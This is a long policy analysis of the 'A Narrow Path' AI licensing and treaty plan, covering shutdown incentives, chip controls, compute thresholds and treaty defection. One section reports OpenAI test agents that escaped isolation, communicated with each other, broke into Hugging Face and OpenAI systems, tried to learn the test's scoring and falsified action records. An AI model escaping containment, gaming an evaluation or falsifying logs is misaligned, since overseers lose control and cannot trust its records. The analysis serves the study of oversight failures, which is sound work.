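A company may keep a dangerous model running because it would pay for only part of the harm, even if its managers are neither malicious nor careless. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company sees a 10% chance that its model will cause $20 billion of harm, and a shutdown would cost it $1 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the company should shut the model down. But if it would have to pay for only 5% of the harm, its own expected loss from waiting is $100 million. That is less than the cost of a shutdown, so it will leave the model running.

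The proposed remedy would move part of the problem to the regulator. On the same numbers, nine in ten shutdowns would prove unnecessary, and a regulator that had to pay $1 billion for each would soon become as reluctant as the company. It would be better for the treasury to pay the compensation, or for the law to allow claims only when the regulator had no reasonable grounds for the shutdown.

The reader later added a different interpretation, suggesting in a note that the regulator's switch is what the plan means by hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into AI chips that let someone locate the chips, limit their use or switch them off. Shutdown by companies would then be a stopgap until such chips were common. This interpretation fits the plan, which discusses cloud providers' duties and hardware-enabled mechanisms in the same section.

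*Keep the Future Human* explains that hardware is easier to control than software, which can be copied at almost no cost and crosses borders easily. A chip might, for example, stop working unless it received a new authorisation every few weeks, so a regulator could shut down a model by withholding authorisation. The regulator would still need to know where the chips were, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out. *The AI regulator's toolbox* suggests a register of the largest chip owners, compiled from declarations by companies such as Nvidia about who buys their chips and by cloud companies about who rents them.

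If this interpretation is correct, the stopgap may have to last a long time. Chip makers first have to agree to build in the feature and show that owners cannot disable it, and chips without it will keep working for years after it is introduced. Once the new chips have replaced the old ones, the regulator would have a very powerful tool, so its independence and competence would matter even more.

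A cheaper improvement would be to make shutdowns less disruptive. The blog post *Idea* proposes a "safe fallback" rule, which would require AI providers to be able to shut down a dangerous model and temporarily switch their customers to a weaker, safer one, much as hospitals must have backup power. In the post's invented example, a company bears only 5% of the harm from its model, but would still choose to shut it down if switching to an older model cut the cost of a shutdown from $1 billion to $50 million. The post doesn't specify which model providers should switch to. The previous generation is an obvious candidate, unless it has the same fault.

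### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

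Of the measures in Phase 0, the ban on AIs that can escape their environment would have applied first. An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Under the plan, OpenAI would have had to remove or constrain this ability, or give up the system. That would have prevented the attack if someone at OpenAI had recognised the behaviour as a breach and acted on it.

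OpenAI also could have used its own switch. On 27 June, eleven days before the main evaluation began, a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. They may have misjudged the danger or been reluctant to interrupt the work. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

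A safety justification for deployment would not have helped, because a research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. The check would have had to come earlier, as a condition of the training licence, and cover testing as a separate setting. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding from later experiments that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. OpenAI could therefore have written an honest and convincing safety case for the product while the same model was unsafe in the laboratory.

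A regulator with its own switch would have had a different difficulty, since nobody knew whose agents were responsible. The attack began on 11 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous AI agents on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether OpenAI had been affected. OpenAI realised that its own agents had carried out the attack only on 20 July, when it wanted help revoking some stolen Hugging Face credentials. The attack was over by then. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many stopped at once.

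The regulator could have shut down every advanced model in the country on 16 July, as ControlAI's essay imagines for an emergency, but few officials would do that over an attack that had already ended. A more useful power would be to order every licensed developer to check its own agents within a day and report back. That would take little effort, and in this case it might have identified OpenAI's agents several days earlier.

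Current and proposed reporting laws would not reliably have ensured that a regulator heard about the break-in either. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the break-in would not meet the EU law's definition of a serious incident because it caused no physical damage, although the European Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches. California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Just Security notes that it requires companies only to report how they are reducing the risk, not to halt deployment.

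Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that companies would have to report only certain events, such as ten deaths or a model hiding its actions from monitoring, and only when they happen outside structured testing. The agents were in a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face, so a company's lawyers could argue that the bill did not require a report, and the Secretary cannot give an order about an event that nobody has reported.

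Several of the plan's backup safeguards in Phase 0 would also have been weaker than they looked, because a single capable model could damage more than one at once. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An emergency switch that runs on the same systems as the model might fail when the company needs it. Auditors rely on records of agents' actions to check a safety justification, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had looked for ways to falsify these records. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained some falsification, all of it small in scale.

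OpenAI has since said it will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause work if the problem stays unresolved. This is the best fix to come out of the incident. The company still controls whether work stops, but someone must now decide to keep it going, so hesitation no longer lets it continue. A regulator could make such a rule a condition of every training licence.

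Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states told the company to preserve its documents. Under *A Narrow Path* the regulator could go much further and prosecute individuals, perhaps including the staff who let the evaluation continue. The threat of prosecution would make the next team quicker to stop. It might also make people reluctant to write down warnings that a prosecutor could later read, and without such warnings nobody would know about the missed chances in June.

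METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether training had reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The July investigation depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI chose which dates it covered, excluded the break-in to its own systems, and could redact any information that was not public. The three investigators stand by their conclusions, but they wrote that they did not want to deter companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls while editing. A licensing law could remove this worry by requiring companies to give investigators access.

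### A regulator that is not independent

*A Narrow Path* says national regulators should have "adequate independence from political decision-making". *Local detours on a narrow path* examines how this requirement would work in China. It compares four assumptions behind the treaty with cases from Chinese regulation of finance, technology, energy and pollution, and uses them to sketch how the treaty might go wrong. It argues from precedent, without interviews or new data, and none of the precedents involves advanced AI. Still, it is the most detailed study of how Phase 0 might fail in a particular country. Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, who helped to write *A Narrow Path*, gave feedback on the study.

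The study first argues that an independent regulator is unrealistic in a one-party state. In 2020 China's securities regulator blocked the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute, under pressure from central authorities alarmed by Jack Ma's public criticism of financial regulation. The two main bodies that regulate AI in China enforce the rules unevenly, in campaigns directed by the state or the Party. In the study's scenario, China signs the treaty and its regulator starts out honest. Under pressure, it overlooks some underreporting of a training run and later a rigged test, until a laboratory is close to superintelligence and the regulator either does not know or is helping.

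The Ant Group case supports a narrower conclusion than the study draws. The regulator obeyed China's leadership, but the case also shows that the leadership could stop one of the country's most powerful companies almost overnight. That power would help if Beijing wanted to prevent superintelligence. The regulator's lack of independence becomes dangerous when the leadership changes its mind, which is more a problem of state defection than of regulation.

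Local governments are a more convincing worry, because they could defeat the policy even if Beijing were sincere. Local officials advance their careers through economic growth, and often have informal deals with business. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by underreporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed them. Local officials might similarly protect an AI company that is the pride of its province, as iFlytek is in Anhui. They might also protect data centres, which matter because the plan relies on cloud providers to check customers and carry out shutdowns.

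The study also predicts that companies will evade the rules on their own. It cites Pinduoduo, a retailer whose apps contained malware that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect excessive data and interfere with rival apps. The company's internal oversight was too weak to prevent this. In the corresponding AI scenario, a laboratory trains several pieces of a model, each below the compute threshold, partly on smuggled chips, and merges them after passing an audit that examined only paperwork. It is far from clear that separately trained pieces would combine into a much more capable model. Even so, an audit of paperwork alone can miss violations, and weak outside scrutiny is not specific to China, since the June alert at OpenAI also went no further than the company's own staff.

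The study's proposed repairs start from the example of China's civil nuclear industry, which most accounts consider well regulated. Its regulators are not independent, because they sit within ministries that the Party leads, but the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects the industry. The study would therefore require competence, transparency and outside verification instead of independence. The treaty could offer equipment and training, described as "capacity-building", to make it possible to observe local officials without insulting them. To counter evasion, the study suggests saving copies of a model during training, checking training logs cryptographically and building security features into chips. It also suggests using the Party committees inside technology companies, if those committees care about safety.

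Outside inspection is the most promising of these, because enforcement in the pollution case improved when inspectors no longer answered to the people they were inspecting. *A Narrow Path* proposes an international inspectorate, but only in Phase 1, so nobody would be checking a captured national regulator during Phase 0. Bringing in some of the inspectors during Phase 0 would provide a backup against this failure. The Party committees are a much weaker safeguard, since they answer to the same leadership as the regulator.

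Capture is possible in a democracy too. In the American version of its brief, ControlAI suggests funding the regulator with fees from the companies it regulates, like those the Food and Drug Administration collects. The fees would protect the regulator if Congress tried to cut its funding, but the FDA collects from a large industry, while only a few companies train the most advanced AI. If five companies paid equal fees and the regulator dissolved one of them, it would lose a fifth of its income. Requiring the other four to make up the difference would solve this, but the regulator would still get all its money from the companies it regulates.

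### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The United States had no AI licensing regulator in June 2026, but its government showed what an emergency shutdown by a politically controlled regulator might look like. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic what officials call an "is informed" letter. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before sharing its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 model with any foreigner, including foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so a day later it cut everyone off.

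The trigger seems to have been a jailbreak, a way around a model's restrictions, which the government feared would give outsiders access to Fable's hacking abilities. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government intended to block the model for everyone and used export controls because they were the tool available.

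Under *A Narrow Path*, Fable's safety justification would have failed when the jailbreak became known, because the company could no longer show that the model stayed within its bounds. The regulator would then have suspended the licence and ordered a shutdown. Commerce did nearly the same without a licensing law. Anthropic obeyed within a day, which suggests that companies will quickly use a costly shutdown switch when a government orders them to, and that the forum reader was right to want the decision in public hands. The order was relatively easy to carry out because Anthropic ran the models itself and had not released the files.

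The official's remark describes something close to a fallback, because the government meant to use the time to repair its defences. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 again with restricted access, and by 1 July it had lifted the restrictions on both models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the episode as part of "recurring flip-flopping". Spencer Fane reports that the government negotiated commitments from Anthropic in exchange for the models' return. The lockdown was supposed to last until the repairs were complete, but neither account shows that they were.

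Alan Rozenshtein, writing for Lawfare, noted that the government had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the argument that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. The government had even denied wanting such a power, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that an executive order had explicitly barred mandatory licensing shortly before. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration finalised a "voluntary" framework in early August and declined to publish it.

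Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell why it acted against Anthropic alone. Just Security reports speculation about a political motive, since the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* traces that dispute to Anthropic's refusal to loosen contract terms that barred using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. None of this proves that the June order was a reprisal, and a serious jailbreak would be a good reason for it. But the uncertainty resembles that in the Ant Group case, where a government also abruptly stopped a company it had another reason to be angry with.

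A licensing law based on *A Narrow Path* could prevent much of this by stating what evidence justifies an emergency shutdown, how soon the regulator must publish its reasons, and what tests a model must pass before it returns to use. The British bill's emergency directions, which expire unless the Home Secretary justifies renewing them, are a reasonable start. The tests for a model's return matter most, because without them a company will do better by lobbying the minister than by fixing the fault.

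## If compute limits stop tracking what AI systems can do

Licensing fails if it covers the wrong models, even if the regulator is honest and companies obey the rules. *A Narrow Path* uses training compute as the main test for which models need a licence. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so a limit that is strict today will be lax in a few years unless someone keeps lowering it.

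### Why the plan counts calculations

A regulator would ideally license models according to how dangerous they are, but nobody can measure this before training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains why compute is a usable substitute. Models trained with more compute usually make smaller errors when they predict text (a lower "loss"), and models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. Compute is also easy to calculate. Cheating is hard, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under a limit generally ends up with a weaker and less risky model.

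That last reason holds only "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". It is reasonable to assume these stay fixed for a year or so, but the plan in *A Narrow Path* has to last twenty years.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, treats a compute threshold as a filter that shows regulators which models to examine. ControlAI's licensing regime uses compute this way, but its prohibitions also cover smaller models. A regulator has little reason to inspect a small model, so it will probably miss any violation. If the threshold no longer identifies the dangerous models, the prohibitions become much harder to enforce too.

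The summary of *A Narrow Path* gives no figure for the compute threshold. The limits of 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 10¹⁷ operations per second for data centres come from ControlAI's later policy brief. The brief lets the regulator's board change them on the advice of a scientific group, but gives no formula or timetable for doing so. *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti co-wrote a year before *A Narrow Path*, proposed regulating AI development above one compute threshold and forbidding it above a higher one. An international body would update both thresholds as new techniques made AI more powerful for the same compute.

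### How fast the limit would have to fall

If efficiency grows g-fold a year, developers need g times less compute each year to train a model of the same ability. A limit that starts at T₀ must then fall to T₀/gᵗ after t years to keep covering models of that ability.

If T₀ = 10²⁵ FLOP and, as an illustration, g = 3, the limit after ten years is 10²⁵/3¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second could reach that limit in two days, but would have needed more than 300 years to reach the original one.

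A recent estimate of g is lower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose a public training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.88 per year.

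For each rate, the table gives the limit that would keep ability fixed and, in brackets, how long the single chip would take to reach that limit.

| Efficiency gain per year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.88-fold | 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP (13 years) | 1.8 × 10²² FLOP (7 months) | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (9 hours) |
| 3-fold | 4.1 × 10²² FLOP (16 months) | 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP (2 days) | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP (3 seconds) |

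The lower rate helps a great deal, but not enough to keep the threshold effective. By the end of the plan's twenty years, a model that would have needed a licence at the start could be trained by anyone with one good chip in one night.

Neither rate is reliable for large models. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, a millionth of ControlAI's threshold. They think data quality may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare, and that developers might eventually run short of good data, although they have no particular reason to expect this. Either would make the real g smaller. But their figure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and much of the recent progress has come from later stages.

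The data centre limit would fail sooner than the training limit. An unlicensed site running just below 10¹⁷ operations a second can do about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Once efficiency has improved by a factor of 3.2, a year of training at that site could produce the equivalent of a 10²⁵ FLOP model. Efficiency would improve that much in less than two years at the lower rate and in about one year at the higher.

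If the board lowered only the training limit, the developer would need a licence, but the data centre would have no duty to check what its customer was doing. So the board would have to lower both limits together. After ten years at the lower rate, the data centre limit would be less than a fifth of the single chip's speed, so everyone who owned such a chip would need a compute licence. Chips with built-in controls would make this easier, but only once they had replaced older chips.

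If the board took two years to respond, the limit would be 3.5 times too high at the lower rate and nine times too high at the higher. A better law would lower both limits by a fixed percentage every year unless the board voted otherwise. This would still require a guess about g. If the law assumed g was 1.88 and it was actually 3, the limit would be ten times too high after five years. But the board would then be correcting a limit that was already falling, which is easier than winning an argument with the industry each time it wanted to lower the limit.

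### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, came close to much larger Western models with far less training compute. Chinese companies had a strong reason to economise because American export controls limited their supply of chips, and a compute threshold would give every developer a similar reason. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes this criticism and adds that researchers find efficiency improvements weekly and publish many of them freely. A threshold would probably have only a modest effect on the largest companies, which already save a lot of money by training efficiently, but it would strongly affect a company just above the limit.

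Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 models had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A compute threshold can count the calculations used for reinforcement learning if the law defines training to include them.

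A limit on training compute does not count the computation a model does later, when someone uses it. Reasoning models such as o3 work through a problem at length before answering, so the same model can do better if its user pays for more computation. These models drove the faster progress that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found on three of four measures of ability. *Keep the Future Human* proposes to cap the compute that AI systems use in operation as well as in training, which would cover reasoning models. *A Narrow Path* would be stronger with such a cap, but the cap on operation would also have to fall as models became more efficient to run.

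In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. On these lines, loss, expressed as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

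Putting this seven into the formula as g would be a mistake, because loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when it trains more efficiently. A compute limit would have caught OpenAI's models more easily than before if they were just much bigger, but it would have missed part of the gain if OpenAI had found much better methods. The trend also covers only one company's models, tested on one kind of text, and its fast part lasts less than a year.

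gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a less alarming explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may therefore have applied a backlog of ordinary human research to a large stock of unused computing power. gw presents this as the explanation to beat and doesn't claim to have proved it. It fits the timing well, and if it is right, the pace should slow once the company has used up the backlog.

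Even a backlog would be a problem for a threshold. If a board had adjusted its limit to the slow progress of 2022 to 2025, the limit would have been out of date within a few months, whoever had done the research.

### Measuring loss or skills instead

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures because he wants developers to adopt loss as a shared safety measure. Each laboratory would commit not to cross an agreed loss threshold until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought this much better than a compute limit, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

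A limit on loss would solve the problem in the table. Loss measures the result of training, so nobody would need to lower the limit as methods improved. A developer could also check the loss during training and stop before crossing the limit.

But a limit on loss would have missed the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the general point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. He published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. He is open to shared measures but warns that laboratories under a loss limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

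Loss also can't help find a hidden developer, because an inspector needs the model to measure it. Regulators can find large data centres from their power use and chip purchases. They could reasonably use compute to find developers, then use loss and tests of the finished model to judge what those developers had built.

ControlAI has moved away from a fixed FLOP limit, and the British bill it drafted contains none. Large providers of computing power would keep a register of their customers, how much each one used and, as far as they knew, what for. The bill's limits would apply to four precursor skills, such as hacking. Developers would have to take set precautions against improving these skills, including filtering their training data. The Home Secretary would have to review the reasoning behind those precautions at least every six months.

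This approach holds up much better as efficiency improves, because a model that is good at hacking falls under it no matter how little compute was used to train it. But it creates uncertainty for developers. The precautions would also have to cover other abilities that are likely to carry over to the precursor skills, such as programming, which nearly every new general-purpose model does better than the last.

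The bill would require the Home Secretary to give priority to monitoring providers with a significant share of national computing power. This is sensible in 2026, but as AI becomes more efficient, the small sites with the lowest priority become the most important to monitor.

### The ban on AIs improving AIs as a backup

Under the plan in *A Narrow Path*, the ban on AIs that improve other AIs should limit the damage if the compute thresholds fail. If people have to do all the research, efficiency should grow only as fast as people can improve it.

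The ban applies where one "found system", such as ChatGPT, improves another. A forum reader said it would be too unpopular to pass at full strength and ineffective if weakened, while *A Narrow Path* predicts that it would affect few activities.

Data filtering shows how serious the ban's drawbacks would be and how much it might achieve. Patel and Han attribute most of the efficiency gain to better data. Some of that gain came from larger collections of web pages and some from more sophisticated filtering. For example, researchers may train a small AI model, called a classifier, to predict which pages will make a larger model perform better. The classifier is a found system used to improve another found system, so on a plain reading the ban would forbid it.

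The ban would therefore reach ordinary work by small research groups, probably further than most readers of the plan expected. It would also slow one of the main sources of efficiency, so it's not as weak as the objection suggests. But a strict version could do harm. The British bill requires developers to filter dangerous material out of their training data by automated or systematic means, most naturally with a trained classifier. Courts would have to decide whether removing weapons research from the data "improves" the model.

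ControlAI's bill avoids this by dropping the term "found systems" and banning only work towards AI that does research with material autonomy. A company could keep its classifiers as long as a person chose and approved the method at each important stage. This weaker ban is less burdensome, but it permits much of the work that raises efficiency.

Even if governments passed the strict version and everyone obeyed, people could still do the research themselves. Another commenter on the forum post thought the plan's main weakness was that regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily stop improvements in algorithms. Some of this research needs little equipment, as Patel and Han's experiments show. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP takes less than three hours on the single chip in the table, and anyone could use such runs to compare one dataset with another.

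How much this matters depends on whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson calls this a key crux in the debate about rapid AI progress. If the important improvements show up only in large experiments, a compute limit also slows research, and the two safeguards support each other. Patel and Han's discussion suggests a mixed answer. They think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which nobody can discover on one chip. But better data may help small models most. A threshold would then hold back research on the biggest models while leaving people free to improve the small ones that need no licence.

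The ban would still gain time. People did most of the research behind the 1.88-fold yearly gain, so 1.88 is a reasonable guess at the yearly gain with the ban in force. If AI doubled the speed of research, each year would bring two years' progress, and g would be 1.88², or about 3.5. The limit would then have to fall as far in ten years as it otherwise would in twenty. On these assumptions, a perfectly enforced ban makes the thresholds last twice as long. That makes the ban well worth having, but the thresholds would still be needed.

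Perfect enforcement is also unlikely once the thresholds have begun to fail. Someone could then train and run a model that is good at AI research at an unmonitored site. Its discoveries would raise g and make the thresholds fail faster. A regulator who saw only a better training recipe would find it hard to tell whether a person or a machine had invented it. The two safeguards are therefore much less independent than "defence in depth" suggests.

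Governments could close the gap by restricting human research too. Barnett's regime would restrict research that increases general AI capabilities or helps developers train across many sites, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists a ban on specific lines of algorithmic research as a possible measure. *A Narrow Path* deliberately leaves people free to improve AI by their own efforts.

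The British bill would allow this to change without a new law. It bans pursuing any goal on a list of "precursor accelerants", which would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The first is automated research. The Home Secretary could add others with Parliament's approval, and more efficient training might well qualify. However, the maximum penalty for pursuing a listed goal is life imprisonment, so a graduate student with one chip would risk the same sentence as someone building a superintelligence. Before using this power, a minister would need a much lighter penalty for small-scale work.

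The board could change the thresholds, but neither the summary of *A Narrow Path* nor ControlAI's brief provides a fallback if no enforceable threshold is low enough. Regulators could test each year whether an unlicensed site can train, within twelve months, a model as capable as those that needed a licence when the law began. Once one can, the law could require every developer's models to pass capability tests before release, however much compute was used to train them. If both limits stayed where ControlAI's brief puts them, regulators should expect to reach that point within about two years.

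## If a state stays out of the treaty, cheats or leaves

Licences and thresholds bind only the companies in countries that adopt them. If one government lets its laboratories carry on, other countries' laws mainly affect where someone builds superintelligence first. The plan in *A Narrow Path* therefore depends on every country that could build superintelligence signing a treaty and keeping to it for twenty years. It could fail if a state refuses to sign, signs and then cheats in secret, or openly leaves.

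According to the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both periods are far shorter than the twenty years that A Narrow Path aims for. These are rough estimates from 2025, and they cover only the time needed to match the leader, who may still be some way from superintelligence. Even so, a treaty among willing countries would probably bring only a short delay unless its members could persuade or restrain the others.

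### The treaty comes before the inspectors

A Narrow Path anticipates defection, meaning that a state breaks or leaves the treaty to gain an advantage. But it puts the treaty in Phase 0 and the international institutions that are supposed to protect it only in Phase 1.

During Phase 0, each government would certify its own compliance. Other members could check its claims against satellite images, chip sales and their own intelligence. These sources can fairly reliably show whether a country has built an enormous data centre, but they reveal little about whether an existing one is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Only inspectors or specially designed chips could establish that.

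A year before A Narrow Path came out, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) separately proposed banning AI systems above an agreed compute limit. Members would have to prohibit military as well as civilian development, which matters because a government that cheats would probably hide the work in a military programme. The proposal also defines a whistleblower as someone who reports unlawful or dangerous development either to the state where it happens or to a trusted international agency. If the state itself is cheating, only a report to the agency would help, and under A Narrow Path the agency would not exist until Phase 1.

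The table sorts the provisions for states in the summary of A Narrow Path and in MIRI's draft.

| Provision | *A Narrow Path* (summary) | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives to join | Perhaps a share in GUARD's research, from Phase 1 | Access to AI chips and supervised AI; security benefits |
| Ways to detect cheating | An international inspection agency, from Phase 1 | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers, intelligence |
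| Penalties for states | None | Sanctions and asset restrictions, then cyber or military operations |
| What to do if the treaty collapses | None | Leaders weigh the risks at the time |

The summary has nothing for the last two rows and covers the first two only from Phase 1 onwards. According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, the full plan addresses defection by states in Phase 1, so the summary may omit some penalties. The licensing regime's penalties cannot substitute for penalties on states, because a government that has decided to cheat will not dissolve its own laboratory.

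A Narrow Path calls for a response that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed", which rules out one powerful country forcing its terms on the rest. The plan is less clear about what a coalition may do. If 150 countries stopped selling chips to one that refused to sign, they would have coordinated with each other and imposed the result on the outsider. The twenty-year goal is probably out of reach without some pressure like this, so the plan should say how much it would accept.

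### Reasons to sign

Gideon Daniel Giftson T, whose sprint entry criticized the plan for ignoring rare shocks, also concluded that states need more incentives to sign the treaty. One of the sprint's reviewers agreed that Phase 0 gives states too little reason to join, in a comment reproduced with the entry's abstract in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*. The abstract does not identify the states that would hold back, but their reasons would differ widely.

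The United States would give up its lead, which MIRI lists among the drawbacks of its own agreement. A country with money and data centres but no leading laboratory might gain by staying out, because companies and researchers who disliked the ban could move there. Members would then lose skilled people to a country their inspectors could not enter. That country could also publish the files of a model more capable than any that members allowed. Members would then have to police the use of that model as well as the training of new ones.

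A poor country with no AI industry would give up very little at first. But it would also be promising not to catch up for twenty years, while companies in richer countries kept selling the models they already had. Giftson's complaint that the licensing framework lacks equity would matter most to such a country. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, dealt with a similar grievance by promising them the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. MIRI's preamble follows this example and seeks to preserve access to the benefits of AI that is well short of superintelligence. A Narrow Path could easily offer the same bargain, since it leaves most AI legal, but the offer would have to be part of the treaty that states sign in Phase 0.

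A more optimistic view is that the treaty needs few rewards. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no country would reject a ban if it understood the threat. Its leaders would want to join and help with enforcement because superintelligence would kill their own people too. This is a good argument when leaders are convinced of the danger. A leader who thinks the danger is small, or trusts the country's own engineers to avoid it, could understand the argument and still refuse to sign.

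### What changes when a country makes its own chips

*Local detours on a narrow path* makes the most developed case that the plan deals with defection too late. China struggles to make the most advanced chips at scale, so it has reason to comply if it wants to keep its reputation and its access to foreign markets. As its own chips and models improve, it will have less to lose by breaking the treaty. The paper uses a simple payoff comparison to show that a country that depends on others for chips has more reason to comply than one that makes its own, especially if other members are slow to enforce the rules.

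Some invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose a government values reaching superintelligence first at 100 and keeping the treaty at zero.

| | Country that imports its best chips | Country that makes its own |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning the race after defecting | 5% | 30% |
| Expected gain | 5 | 30 |
| Cost of lost chips, trade and reputation | 30 | 10 |
| Net result of defecting | −25 | +20 |

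The first government keeps the treaty and the second breaks it, even though they want the same thing. Sanctions that lowered the second government's result by another 25 would bring it to −5, so it would comply.

That margin is small, and suspicion could eliminate it. Suppose joining the race would spare the second government a loss of 20 if its rival were cheating. If it puts the chance of cheating at 50%, defecting gains it another 10 on average, which raises its result from defecting from −5 to +5. If inspections reduced that chance to 10%, the result would be −3 and the government would stay. Inspectors are therefore useful even when every member is honest, because they let members prove it, and this is a strong reason to have them in Phase 0.

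The same numbers can be used to test the claim that countries would join if they understood the threat. Suppose there are no sanctions or suspicions, but the second government thinks any superintelligence it built would have a 10% chance of destroying the country, a loss of 1,000. It has a 30% chance of building one, so its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 30. Its result from defecting falls from +20 to −10, and it complies out of self-interest. If it puts the danger at 5%, the result is +5 and it defects. It stays in the treaty only if it puts the danger above about 6.7%, so two governments could take the risk seriously and still choose differently. ControlAI's effort to persuade lawmakers of the danger may therefore do as much to keep countries in the treaty as to get it signed.

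The study treats the United States as already self-sufficient. This is only partly right, since the country depends on TSMC's factories and Dutch machines for its best chips. A coalition that included Taiwan and the Netherlands could put real pressure on Washington, but it is hard to imagine those two governments doing so, because both rely on American protection. The United States is therefore as independent in practice as a country that makes its own chips, though more for political than industrial reasons.

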